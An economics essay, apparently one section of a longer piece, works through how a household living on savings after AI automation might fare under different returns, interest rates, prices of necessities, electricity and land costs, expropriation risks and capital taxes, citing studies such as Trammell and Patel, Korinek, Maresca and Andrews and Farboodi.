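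Private companies' share of American corporate capital has also risen, from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in secret technology, which is hard for outsiders to assess. Large investors can send experts to examine it, but small investors have to guess, so they offer less. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, companies would have even less reason to sell shares to everyone else.

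Trammell and Patel give the example of the AI company xAI. When they wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest in it directly, but an American saving for retirement through an employer's plan could not.

Small investors have some access to private companies through public ones that own parts of them, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. AI might also make it easier to value secret technology and to pool small savings. A modest gap in returns would be bearable. If large investors earned 30 percent a year and small ones 28 percent, a small investor would have about 27 percent less after 20 years than a large investor who started with the same amount. This would lower the household's share of wealth but hardly affect its ability to pay its bills. The household would be far worse off if it missed the boom altogether because the profits went to companies that never sold shares to the public.

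### What obsolescence does to returns

Albrecht, replying to Trammell and Patel, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60 or 70 percent, but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in everything, the share reaches 100 percent only if capital keeps accumulating forever. That requires returns to stay high enough to satisfy savers, however much capital already exists. Albrecht supposes that savers want about 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. Scarce land or energy could push returns below that level.

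This is a good objection to a prediction about the distant future, but it matters less to a household that has to get through the next few decades, because returns could stay above 20 percent for a long time before they fell. Albrecht's other argument, that fast progress makes old machines obsolete and their owners bear the loss, is more worrying. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, compared with the traditional 5 to 10 percent for capital in general.

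Suppose a chip costs $100, earns $33 in a year and then sells for $70 because better chips have come out. Its owner has earned 3 percent. If the chip had held its value as well as the machines in the automated economy do, the return would have been 28 percent.

Later returns depend on whether the chip's earnings fall along with its price. If a chip of that quality still earns $33 in the second year but now costs only $70, the return is 17 percent that year and 37 percent in the third. Obsolescence then holds returns down only briefly. But if earnings also fall by 30 percent a year, because there are more chips than useful work for them, the return stays at 3 percent however fast chips improve, and customers get most of the benefit. The old disagreement about weak links therefore matters directly to owners, because if machines run short of useful work, investors can earn low returns even when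 progress is very fast.

### How good news can lower share prices

Expected growth also changes what investors will pay today for future income. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain the connection. People who expect to be much richer soon save less and borrow more, which raises real interest rates. The standard formula is

r = ρ + *c*g

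where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting. The number *c* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *c* is 1, an extra dollar means half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If *c* is 2, it means a quarter as much. With impatience at 1 percent and *c* at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and explosive growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

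Fear that AI will kill everyone has a similar effect on interest rates, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. High rates would therefore be ambiguous evidence of a coming boom.

Higher rates make any given future income worth less today. If a share pays dividends of D in the coming year, and they then grow at the rate g for ever, its price is

P = D / (r − g) = D / (ρ + (*c* − 1)g)

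Take impatience of 1 percent and a *c* of 2, and suppose investors learn that growth will be 10 percent a year from now on instead of 2 percent. The interest rate rises from 5 to 21 percent. The share's price falls from 33 times its dividend to 9 times, a drop of 73 percent, even though the dividends will now grow five times as fast. If *c* is 1, the two effects cancel and the price doesn't change. If *c* is below 1, the price rises. (One sentence in the 2023 draft has this condition backwards, but the example that follows it is right.)

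The fall would hurt most if it came just after a household lost its wages. Our household's $300,000 of shares would fall to $82,000, which would last about two and a half years even at a return of 21 percent. Without the good news, the shares would have gone on earning 5 percent and the money would have lasted about nine years. A household that still had wages and reinvested its dividends would be back to $300,000 in about seven years, and would then be better off than before the fall.

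Automation might also increase the profits of existing companies. If capital's share of income rose from 40 to 100 percent and dividends rose in proportion, dividends would be two and a half times as large, but the companies' stock would still lose about a third of its value.

All this depends on *c*, and economists have not settled its value. Chow and colleagues note that studies of the whole economy often use values above 1 and studies of asset prices values below 1. They also cite an estimate of about 10, based on the behaviour of mortgage borrowers, at which good news about growth would make share prices fall very steeply. Their own evidence, from up to 89 countries, suggests a lower value. A rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in real interest rates, which in the simple formula means a *c* of about 0.5. At that value, good news about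 growth would raise share prices. But expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in rates, and nobody has seen how investors respond to news of 10 or 30 percent growth.

### A race to own AI before it arrives

Interest rates could also rise because people compete to be rich by the time the boom begins. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all workers at an uncertain date. On that date, each household receives a share of the AI workers based on how much capital it owns. In the main version, a household with 10 percent more capital than another gets 10 percent more AI workers.

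One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition, because owning capital now brings a claim on future AI workers as well as its ordinary return. A loan brings only interest, so nobody will lend unless the interest makes up for the missing claim. Everyone also saves more, which lowers the ordinary return on capital. Since all households do this, none gets ahead, and all of them have consumed less.

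AI workers can also be divided more unequally than wealth. Suppose two households own $50,000 and $150,000. Under the main assumption, they receive 25 and 75 percent of the AI workers, in proportion to their wealth. If the formula squares wealth instead, they receive 10 and 90 percent.

A 16 percent interest rate may not be good news for a household in this model. The household could live on the interest for a while, but by lending its money instead of owning capital, it would give up its claim on the AI workers. The race to own these workers is probably less intense in reality than in the model, which fixes their number and divides them according to wealth on a single day. In practice, companies could keep building more, and later investors could still own some of them.

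Maresca has since reached almost the opposite result in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the paper's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20. In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who already own risky assets. People who keep their savings in safe bonds, including a household like ours, may expect to lose their wages and gain little from AI, so they are willing to save at almost no interest.

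### What bond prices show so far

Bond yields provide some evidence about which of these forces is stronger. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple formula, yields should have risen if the releases led investors to expect faster growth. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

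The paper then splits the releases by how predictions changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. After 17 of them, forecasters expected general AI sooner than before, and after 13 they expected it later. The fall in yields came almost entirely from the first group. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the main reason. The result calls for some caution because it rests on so few dates. It holds up reasonably well when any one release is left out, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

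In the simplest model, the fall means each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to about 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth. It is hard to believe investors became that gloomy, and the paper discusses other explanations. One is Maresca's, that the buyers of safe bonds expect to lose from AI even if the economy gains. Another is that the gains go to rich people, who save most of them and so push interest rates down.

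A third explanation is that faster growth makes the American government more likely to pay its debts. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. With an extra 0.5 points, the debt would level off near 124 percent of national output by 2055 instead of reaching 172 percent. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that the price of insuring the debt against default fell around the releases, as it should have if investors had come to see the debt as safer.

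In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep to themselves, and rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reading is that investors expect closed models to make a few owners rich and open models to spread the gains more widely.

Some officials still expect interest rates to rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a Federal Reserve governor who argues that companies will borrow heavily to invest in AI, while households will save less because they expect higher wages. The argument about saving fails for people who expect to lose their wages, since they have a strong reason to save more.

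Bond yields do not suggest that investors as a group expect explosive growth soon. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. By Chow and colleagues' estimates, that rate was consistent with growth of about 2.6 percent a year. If Maresca's later model is right, however, low yields would be very weak evidence, because they would stay low even if a boom were coming.

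### Choosing what to hold

Even shares in AI companies may not gain much from AI's growth, because a successful technology doesn't always reward the people who invest in it. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the gains from railways went to people who could buy and sell goods more cheaply, rather than to the railways' owners. AI companies may compete their profits away, promise to give them up, or lose them to a government that takes the companies over. The most successful AI company may also be one that nobody can buy shares in yet.

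Shares in a single industry can also fall a long way together. If our household held only chip shares and they fell by a quarter, it would lose $75,000, or nearly two years' spending.

A broad index fund reduces the risk of picking the wrong company. It also holds the businesses that use AI and any new ones that go public. It can't protect its owner from a general fall in share prices, which is the reason to consider bonds and cash. The table shows what might happen to $100,000 when investors learn that growth will be about 10 percent a year. The first two columns use the formulas above, and the third uses Maresca's later result.

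| $100,000 held in | Interest rates rise a lot (*c* = 2) | Interest rates rise less (*c* = 1) | Safe rates fall to nearly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, such as short-term deposits | $100,000, then 21% a year | $100,000, then 11% | $100,000, then almost nothing |
| Ten-year inflation-linked bond | $24,000, then 21% | $47,000, then 11% | Slightly more than $100,000, then a low return |
| Broad index fund | $27,000, then 21% | $100,000, then 11% | Uncertain at first, then over 20% on average, at high risk |

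Long-term bonds do badly whenever rates rise, because their owner has agreed to a low return for ten years. They mainly suit someone who will hold them until they mature and wants to know exactly how much money they will pay. Cash does best in the first column, as long as banks pass the higher rates on to savers, and worst in the third.

If our household kept all of its $300,000 in the index fund, it would run out of money in about two and a half years in the first case. If it kept everything in cash, it would run out after seven and a half years in the third. With $180,000 in cash and $120,000 in the fund, it could live indefinitely in both. In the first case, it would have about $213,000 after shares fell, and at a 21 percent return it needs $210,000 to live indefinitely. In the third, it could live on the cash for four and a half years while the fund grew to around $270,000, if the fund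 earned 20 percent every year and did not fall at the start. Returns that high come with large risks, so the household might easily do much worse.

The household does worse in the middle column, at 11 percent. Its money lasts about 15 years whether it holds cash or shares, since both earn the same. It would need about $383,000 to live on its capital indefinitely, even though the economy doubles every seven years.

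## Whether necessities become cheaper

The calculations so far assume that the household spends $40,000 a year, or $12,000 for the poorer household. Automation would change these costs, and lower costs would help as much as larger savings. If the same food, housing and care cost half as much, the household would need half the capital.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) argues that what matters is how prices change relative to one another, in reply to some people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to make almost everything cheap. If the price of a robot falls from a year's rent to a month's rent, a household whose wealth consists of robots can pay for only one-twelfth as much rent by selling them.

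### Which prices should fall

Korinek works out which prices will fall by separating reproducible inputs, which people can make more of, from irreproducible ones. Chips and robots are reproducible, even when they are expensive. One of Nvidia's best chips cost about $60,000 in 2024, partly because few factories could make it, but Korinek was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. Land is irreproducible. Builders can use less of it by building upwards, but they can't make more of it in the middle of a city. Energy and raw materials are in between, because their supply is limited at any given time but people keep finding ways to get more.

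Laws can make things scarce too. A patented medicine may cost very little to make and still be too expensive for many patients. Similarly, robots that could put up a block of flats in a week would do little to lower rents in a city that doesn't permit new ones.

Some services may stay expensive because customers want a person to provide them. Korinek's examples include therapists, childcare workers, athletes and clergy. The law may also require a human doctor or lawyer, even if that person only passes on an AI's advice.

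Services like these tend to get more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive, which economists call the Baumol effect. A barber gives about as many haircuts in a day as fifty years ago. If factory workers now produce and earn three times as much, barbers' pay has to keep up or they will leave for factory jobs. A haircut then costs three times as many factory goods as before.

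The Baumol effect depends on rising wages, so full automation could reverse it. If nobody can find well-paid work, a human nanny will be cheap. Partial automation is the harder case for our household. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues' model for Anthropic, pay outside office jobs is a third higher than it would be without AI, so a translator who has just been laid off would also have to pay more for childcare and home repairs.

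The record since 2000 fits this pattern fairly well. American consumer prices rose 87 percent overall between 2000 and 2025. The official index for televisions, which counts a better picture as a price cut, fell more than 95 percent. New car prices rose only about 25 percent, and grocery prices rose about as much as prices overall. But rents more than doubled, and the price of hospital services more than tripled. Wages explain only part of the increase in hospital prices, because insurance and a lack of competition also affect them.

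### A budget with the labour taken out

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average American household spent $81,905 in 2025. About $53,000 of that went on food, shelter, energy and other utilities, transport and health care. The table shows those five items scaled down in proportion to total our household's $40,000. This budget leaves nothing for clothes or holidays, though $40,000 is slightly more than the poorest fifth of households spend on everything.

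The survey doesn't divide prices into labour, capital and land, so the division here is a rough guess, meant only to show how the calculation works. Labour includes all the work from the farm to the checkout. Land includes the value of its location, and energy means fuel and power, excluding delivery costs.

| Yearly cost | Today | Labour | Machines and buildings | Land | Energy | Labour free | Labour free, land and energy triple |
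|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | $8,000 | $4,800 | $1,900 | $500 | $800 | $3,200 | $5,800 |
| Shelter | $13,300 | $1,300 | $6,700 | $5,300 | – | $12,000 | $22,600 |
| Energy and utilities | $5,600 | $1,100 | $2,200 | – | $2,300 | $4,500 | $9,100 |
| Transport, without fuel | $8,200 | $4,900 | $2,500 | – | $800 | $3,300 | $4,900 |
| Health care | $4,900 | $3,700 | $1,000 | – | $200 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
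| **Total** | **$40,000** | **$15,800** | **$14,300** | **$5,800** | **$4,100** | **$24,200** | **$44,000** |

If labour became free and nothing else changed, the bill for necessities would fall by about 40 percent. If land and energy also tripled in price, the bill would be 10 percent higher than today, and shelter would take more than half of it. Even with free labour, the household would be worse off if land and energy prices rose above about 2.6 times today's level.

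Required capital changes in the same proportion:

| How savings grow | Today's prices | Labour free | Labour free, land and energy triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% a year | $502,000 | $304,000 | $552,000 |
| 30% a year | $152,000 | $92,000 | $168,000 |
| Smooth hyperbola, first doubling in 20 years | $800,000 | $484,000 | $880,000 |

If labour were free, the household's $300,000 would be almost enough at a return of 8.3 percent, far below the return it would need from a boom at today's prices.

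These figures assume that prices change on the day the wages stop. On the hyperbola, if labour became free only after the first 20 years, the household would need $721,000 instead of $484,000, because most of the capital pays for those early years. By contrast, if land and energy prices tripled only after 20 years, the household would need less, $820,000 instead of $880,000.

The table also holds the cost of machines and buildings constant, though automation would push it both up and down. Robots would make them cheaper to build, but an investor who can earn 28 percent elsewhere won't build a house for a return of 5 percent. A building that costs $200,000 has to bring in $10,000 a year at the lower return and $56,000 at the higher one, before repairs. Construction costs would have to fall by 82 percent to keep the rent on new buildings where it is. Rents need not jump at once, because existing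 homes would still be there, but they could rise a long way before building more became worthwhile.

The household could also cut its costs by moving. Much of what it pays for land is the price of living near jobs it no longer has. If it moved somewhere with land at a quarter of the price, its bill in the worst case would fall from $44,000 to about $32,000, though it might have to leave friends, relatives and a good hospital behind.

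### What a return can buy

A single figure for the real return can be very misleading when prices move this far apart. AI is the extreme example. By Korinek's figures, better software has cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and chips have become twice as efficient every two years. Those two trends alone would cut the price of the same AI by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Cash that earned no interest would therefore have returned about 250 percent a year, measured in the AI it could buy. But a typical $20 monthly subscription is only 0.6 percent of a $40,000 annual budget, so the household would hardly notice if AI became free.

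The same problem affects the high returns in models of full automation. In the AK model described earlier, a return of 28 percent means that 100 machines become 128 after a year, allowing for wear. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, expects the price of machine-made goods to keep falling if AI turns out well, while inputs such as the "human touch" hold back the rest of the economy. If machines lose 15 percent of their value each year relative to food and shelter, the owner's return in food and shelter is

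1.28 × 0.85 − 1 ≈ 9%

The household would then need about $474,000, instead of $162,000, to live on its capital indefinitely. Its $300,000 would last about twelve years in an economy where the number of machines could double in less than three years.

Official inflation figures would only partly correct for this, because they reflect what people buy on average. If half of all spending goes on machine-made goods that get 20 percent cheaper each year, and half on housing and other things that get 10 percent more expensive, average prices fall by 5 percent a year. An investment that grows by 10 percent a year in dollars then has an official real return of nearly 16 percent. But a tenant who spends almost everything on rent gains almost nothing from it, because the rent rises as fast as the investment.

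### Data centres and electricity bills

Electricity is the first necessity that households and AI visibly compete for. American households paid 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and the government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, forecast 18.2 cents for 2026. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that residential prices have risen 33 percent since 2019. It is hard to establish how much of this rise is due to data centres.

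Data centres may have lowered household electricity bills. Much of the price of electricity pays for lines and power stations that cost the same however much current flows. If a network costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, that cost comes to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours without needing new lines, it falls to 8 cents. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres cut residential prices by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024.

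Data centres may choose states where power is getting cheaper anyway, so Watten and colleagues needed something that attracts them but doesn't affect electricity prices directly. They used the length of motorway planned for each state in 1947, because fibre-optic cables often follow motorways. This is a clever choice, but motorways also attract factories and warehouses, which could spread the cost of the network in the same way.

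Two other studies found small increases. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) describes one that found the largest effect at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates* describes another, in which doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a rise of 0.62 percent, or less than $1 a month for a typical household. That study found the effect mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no statistically significant effect at investor-owned ones. Because the two studies' results conflict on which customers pay more, it is hard to put much weight on their estimates. But the effect on the average bill was probably small, at least up to 2024.

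Wholesale electricity prices have risen more. *Processing Power*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), estimates that data centres had raised them by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025 and by 15 percent in northern Virginia, where many data centres stand. In the region run by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, the cost of wholesale power was 46 percent higher in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier (Utility Dive, 2026). PJM's independent monitor attributes about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of the price to existing and expected data centres, counting only the payments that power stations receive for being available.

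The effect could grow as companies build data centres faster. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced for 2030. Households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The extra cost falls to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour if companies can build gas power stations next to the data centres. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the savings they found.

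Even so, these are far short of the tripling in the budget above. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, expect data centres to add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to American inflation in 2030. On a budget of $40,000, that is between $16 and $52 a year. But this forecast is for a data-centre boom in an otherwise ordinary economy, so we can infer little from it about an economy in which robots do most of the work and factories double in number every few years.

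### Bidding against machines for land

The pessimistic view of such an economy is that demand from machines will price out people who own little. Korinek writes that before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input, and the population grew until most people earned only enough to survive. In an automated economy, machines, which don't need food, could multiply until land and energy ran short.

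Cheap machines can make land expensive. Suppose an acre of solar panels produces $10,000 worth of electricity a year. If the panels cost $9,500 a year to own and run, the solar company can pay at most $500 in rent, and a farmer who can pay $700 keeps the field. If robots cut the cost of the panels to $2,000, the company can pay up to $8,000, and the farmer loses the field unless food prices rise. Competition between solar companies would normally lower the price of electricity and limit the rent they could pay, unless demand from a growing number of machines kept the price up.

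Optimists point again to the small share of world income that goes to natural resources. Trammell and Patel, citing work by Eden and Kuruc, put it at about 5 percent, much less than in the distant past, and think it may stay low for a long time. The share is much higher if it includes city land, but the owner of a robot factory has little reason to pay for a site near other people.

But a small share of income going to resources is weak evidence that a household's rent will stay low. If landowners keep receiving the same share of income and the amount of land stays the same, the average rent per acre rises as fast as output, so it is a hundred times as high when the economy is a hundred times as large.

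Whether our household could keep paying depends on the gap between the return on its savings and the economy's growth rate. Suppose labour is free in the automated economy that grows by 18 percent a year and returns 28 percent, and the household's $9,900 for land and energy rises by 18 percent every year. The household would need about $180,000 in total, so its $300,000 would be enough. But if its savings grew only as fast as the economy, as in the hopeful calculations earlier, it would have to set aside the full $9,900 today for each future year of land and energy. Thirty years would take $297,000, which is nearly all it has, and no sum would cover these costs forever.

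That is probably too gloomy about energy, since people can keep building power stations for decades before sunlight runs short. It may also be too gloomy about cheap rural land, at least until it is needed for machines. For land that stays in demand, the real protection is to own some of it or to receive part of the rent. Trammell and Patel note that governments can tax land without driving it abroad or reducing its supply. If a government collected all the rent and shared it out equally, each person could afford to rent an average share of the land, however high rents went.

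A household that owns its home outright doesn't have to wait for such a tax. In the case where land and energy prices triple, a tenant's yearly bill rises from $40,000 to $44,000, while an owner's bill, which excludes the cost of shelter, falls from $26,700 to $21,400. The owner would also have to pay for repairs and property tax, and the property tax might well rise with the value of the land.

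## How owners lose capital, and how often

A paid-off home or an index fund supports the household only while the household still owns it. Suppose that every year carries the same small chance, *h*, of losing everything to a revolution, a confiscation or a worthless currency. The chance of still owning it after *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, which is very close to

e^(−*hT*)

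| Yearly risk of losing everything | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |

If the chance of losing everything is 2 percent a year, a household that waits 20 years for a boom has a one in three chance of owning nothing when it arrives. Larger savings don't improve these odds. If a new government cancels all shares, an owner with $3 million in shares loses them all, as does an owner with $300,000. By contrast, when brokers took 2 percent a year in the earlier example, the average loss was the same, but the household could make up for it by starting with a third more capital.

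A shorter wait helps, though the household has little control over how long it waits. A job helps too, because someone who loses their savings while still earning can start saving again.

Holding assets in several countries may help most. Suppose the household splits its $300,000 equally between two countries, each with a 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything held there, and the risks are independent. After 20 years, the chance that it has lost everything falls from 33 to 11 percent, but the chance that it has kept everything also falls, from 67 to 45 percent. In the remaining 44 percent of cases it has lost half, so it gains from the split only if it can live on the other half. Larger savings help here too, because half of them is more likely to be enough to live on.

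### Markets that disappeared

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024*, by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, covers 23 national stock markets from 1900. Investors as a group lost everything in only two of them, Russia and China, where communist governments took private property after the revolutions of 1917 and 1949. Neither market reopened until the early 1990s.

The 23 markets were open for about 2,700 years in total, so two total losses imply a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent. At that rate, 98.5 percent of owners would still have their property after 20 years. But the list omits several countries in eastern Europe. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* gives no reopening date for the exchanges of Poland (closed in 1939), Romania (1947) and Hungary (1948), all of which came under communist rule. Including them raises the risk to nearly 0.2 percent a year. That estimate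 is probably a little too high for the whole world, since it adds three failures without adding markets that survived elsewhere.

A partial loss can also ruin a household that lives on its savings. German shares lost 88 percent of their real value between 1939 and 1948, and Japanese shares lost 96 percent. French shares lost 78 percent in five years. Including Russia and China, at least five of the 23 markets lost more than three quarters of their value at some point between 1900 and 1949. The yearly risk of such a loss in that half-century was therefore at least 0.45 percent. At that rate, 91 percent of owners would avoid such a loss over 20 years. The risk in the bad decades was much higher than the average since 1900.

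Owners who could wait often recovered. According to Credit Suisse's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2015*, German shares rose by 4,373 percent in real terms from 1949 to 1959, so someone who held on throughout ended up with over five times the pre-war value. In Japan, an owner who also held on got back about two thirds of the pre-war value. Our household could not have waited, because an 88 percent loss would reduce its $300,000 to $36,000, less than a year's spending.

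Losses on this scale also affect what counts as a normal return. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share prices for 39 markets from 1921 to 1996. American prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median elsewhere was 0.8 percent. These figures leave out dividends. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies an investment by about 23 and the median rate by less than 2. Several calculations in earlier sections use returns from the American market, the century's most successful.

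An investor who owned a little of every market did much better than one who owned a single unlucky market. A summary of an earlier version of the study, NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), compares two world indices. One counts each market only since its last interruption and rises by 5.35 percent a year. The other includes markets that failed, with their owners' loss counted as 50 percent, and rises by 4.74 percent. The published version of the study used a loss of 75 percent. Białkowski and Ronn (2014) argue in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* that the right figure is 100 percent, because an asset is worth nothing to someone who has no rights over it.

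At the end of 1899, Russia made up 5.9 percent of the world's stock market and China 0.3 percent. An investor who had then spread $300,000 across the world's markets in proportion to their size would have lost holdings bought for about $19,000 in the Russian and Chinese revolutions. A Russian who had invested only in Russia would have lost everything. World funds now offer less of this protection because they are less evenly spread. Britain, the largest market in 1899, had 24 percent of the total, while the United States now has about 62 percent (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*). A household with $300,000 in a world fund therefore has about $186,000 in American shares.

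Foreign holdings carry risks of their own. The trade publication Investment Officer lists 2022 as the Russian market's second total loss. Foreigners bore that loss because they could no longer sell their Russian shares after the invasion of Ukraine, while Russians kept theirs. Białkowski and Ronn point out that Allied investors also lost their property in enemy countries during the Second World War.

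Selling in time would be difficult. In the year before they closed, markets that never reopened fell by 27 percent, and those that later recovered fell by 16 percent. Few investors could tell from a 20 percent fall which kind of market they were in. Dimson and colleagues also tested whether an index of geopolitical threats predicts world share returns, and found no relationship either a month or a year ahead.

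### Which owners lost

A revolution like Russia's or China's takes from large and small owners alike. Some shareholders may have saved a little if their company had assets abroad, as some Chinese companies did in Hong Kong. Russia paid British and French bondholders some compensation in the 1980s and 1990s, but by then they had lost more than 99 percent of their bonds' value.

Inflation mostly hurts people who own cash and bonds, often people of modest means who wanted to be safe. German prices rose by 209 billion percent in 1922–23. After a rise like that, $300,000 in a savings account would buy what a seventieth of a cent bought before. People who owned houses or had large debts did far better. A household that holds several years' spending in cash to survive a fall in share prices, as an earlier section suggested, is exposed to this danger.

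Bonds and shares can also lose most of their value together. German bonds lost 91 percent in the same years that German shares lost 88 percent. So although Dimson and colleagues report that a mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds has never lost more than half its real value, that can't be true of every country.

Levies on wealth have usually been gentler on small owners. West Germany's equalisation law of 1952 charged people half the value of the property they had held in 1948, and used the money to help those who had lost their homes and savings in the war. Owners could pay over about 30 years. A levy like this on $300,000 would take $5,000 a year before interest, adding an eighth to what our household now spends. Japan's levy of 1946 exempted small fortunes and took between 25 and 90 percent of larger ones.

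Nationalisation has mostly affected the shareholders of particular companies. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments in developing countries took over hundreds of foreign-owned firms, often in oil and mining, but this became rare in the 1980s. Britain nationalised whole industries after the Second World War, including railways and steel, and paid the shareholders. Payment at the market price would not count as expropriation as defined here, but a household could still miss out on large gains if the government bought its shares in an AI company just before the company's profits rose sharply.

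Owners who belonged to a persecuted group lost their property however much they owned. Białkowski and Ronn criticise earlier studies for treating German shares as an ordinary investment after 1933, when the state could strip anyone it chose of their rights. A national share index does not show that Jewish shareholders lost everything, so records of market returns understate how often individual owners lost their property. Białkowski and Ronn accept that their own assumption overstates the losses, because it treats every owner in such a country as having lost everything.

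### Why AI could change the odds

The risk of political upheaval may depend more on how much the economy changes than on how much time passes. The world economy has been doubling about every 20 years, so a risk of 0.2 percent a year is also a risk of about 4 percent per doubling. If AI brought ten doublings in ten years, the yearly rate would give a 2 percent chance of losing everything, and the rate per doubling would give 33 percent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because no country has ever grown that fast.

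A loss would also be harder to recover from. Many Germans and Japanese who lost their savings in the war went back to work, and wages rose quickly in the boom that followed, but our household would have no wages to rebuild its savings with. The governments that spared small owners in the past also needed their work and taxes, which governments might not need after full automation.

Most of the great confiscations followed wars, in countries that were desperately short of money. An AI boom would make such seizures less likely, because a government whose tax revenue doubled every few years would have much less need to take anyone's savings. But it would not protect owners from a ruler who wants control rather than money.

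Even a low risk of losing capital adds up if people expect to live on it for generations. If each fortune had a 0.2 percent chance of being lost each year, 18 percent would be gone within a century. *Dos Capital* notes that Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-growing fortunes implicitly assumes that property claims will be respected indefinitely, however large they become.

### When the state stops an asset from working

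A government can stop an owner from earning money from an asset without taking it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted that October. Anthropic still owned the models but couldn't sell access to them for 19 days, until they returned on 1 July.

A nineteen-day ban costs about 5 percent of a year's sales. A longer ban would do lasting damage, because AI equipment loses value so quickly. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year, a two-year ban destroys about half its value, even if the owner gets it back in perfect condition. The same ban would do almost no harm to farmland. The chip's owner might also struggle to claim compensation, since nobody has taken the chip.

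Such orders target one company at a time, so most would barely affect a household with a broad fund. A government restriction on all advanced AI at once would have a noticeable effect, and could also delay the boom the household was waiting for.

### The case for taxing capital

Trammell and Patel expect automation to concentrate wealth without limit, so they want governments to take some capital from its owners through a tax with higher rates for larger fortunes, ideally worldwide. They think this tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because high pay would no longer be needed to reward hard work, and voters tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages.

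Such a tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth in a fully automated economy depends on how much people reinvest. If the tax reduced reinvestment from 70 to 60 percent of output in the economy that grows by 18 percent a year, growth would fall to 15 percent. After 20 years, output would be 16 times its starting level instead of 29 times. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth because they see no other way to limit inequality.

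They expect a tax on large inheritances to do less harm. About half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend but died too soon to use, so taxing it would discourage less saving. The government could use the revenue to top up small inheritances or give every newborn some capital.

Trammell later added a tax that would not discourage saving, at least in the simple AK model. The government taxes everything people buy at one flat rate and pays the money back in equal amounts. Suppose the rate is 20 percent and capital returns 28 percent. Someone with $100 can buy $83 worth of goods now, or wait a year and buy $107 worth. Waiting brings 28 percent more, as it would without the tax. A 20 percent tax on the return itself would cut the reward for waiting to 22.4 percent.

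A household gains from this tax whenever it spends less than the average. The average American household spent about $82,000 in 2025, so a 20 percent tax would fund a yearly payment of about $16,400 to each household. Our household would pay $8,000 in tax on its $40,000 of spending, for a net gain of $8,400. If average spending then grew by 18 percent a year and our household's stayed the same, the payment would cover all its spending and the tax on it in a little over six years. At 2 percent growth, that would take more than 50 years.

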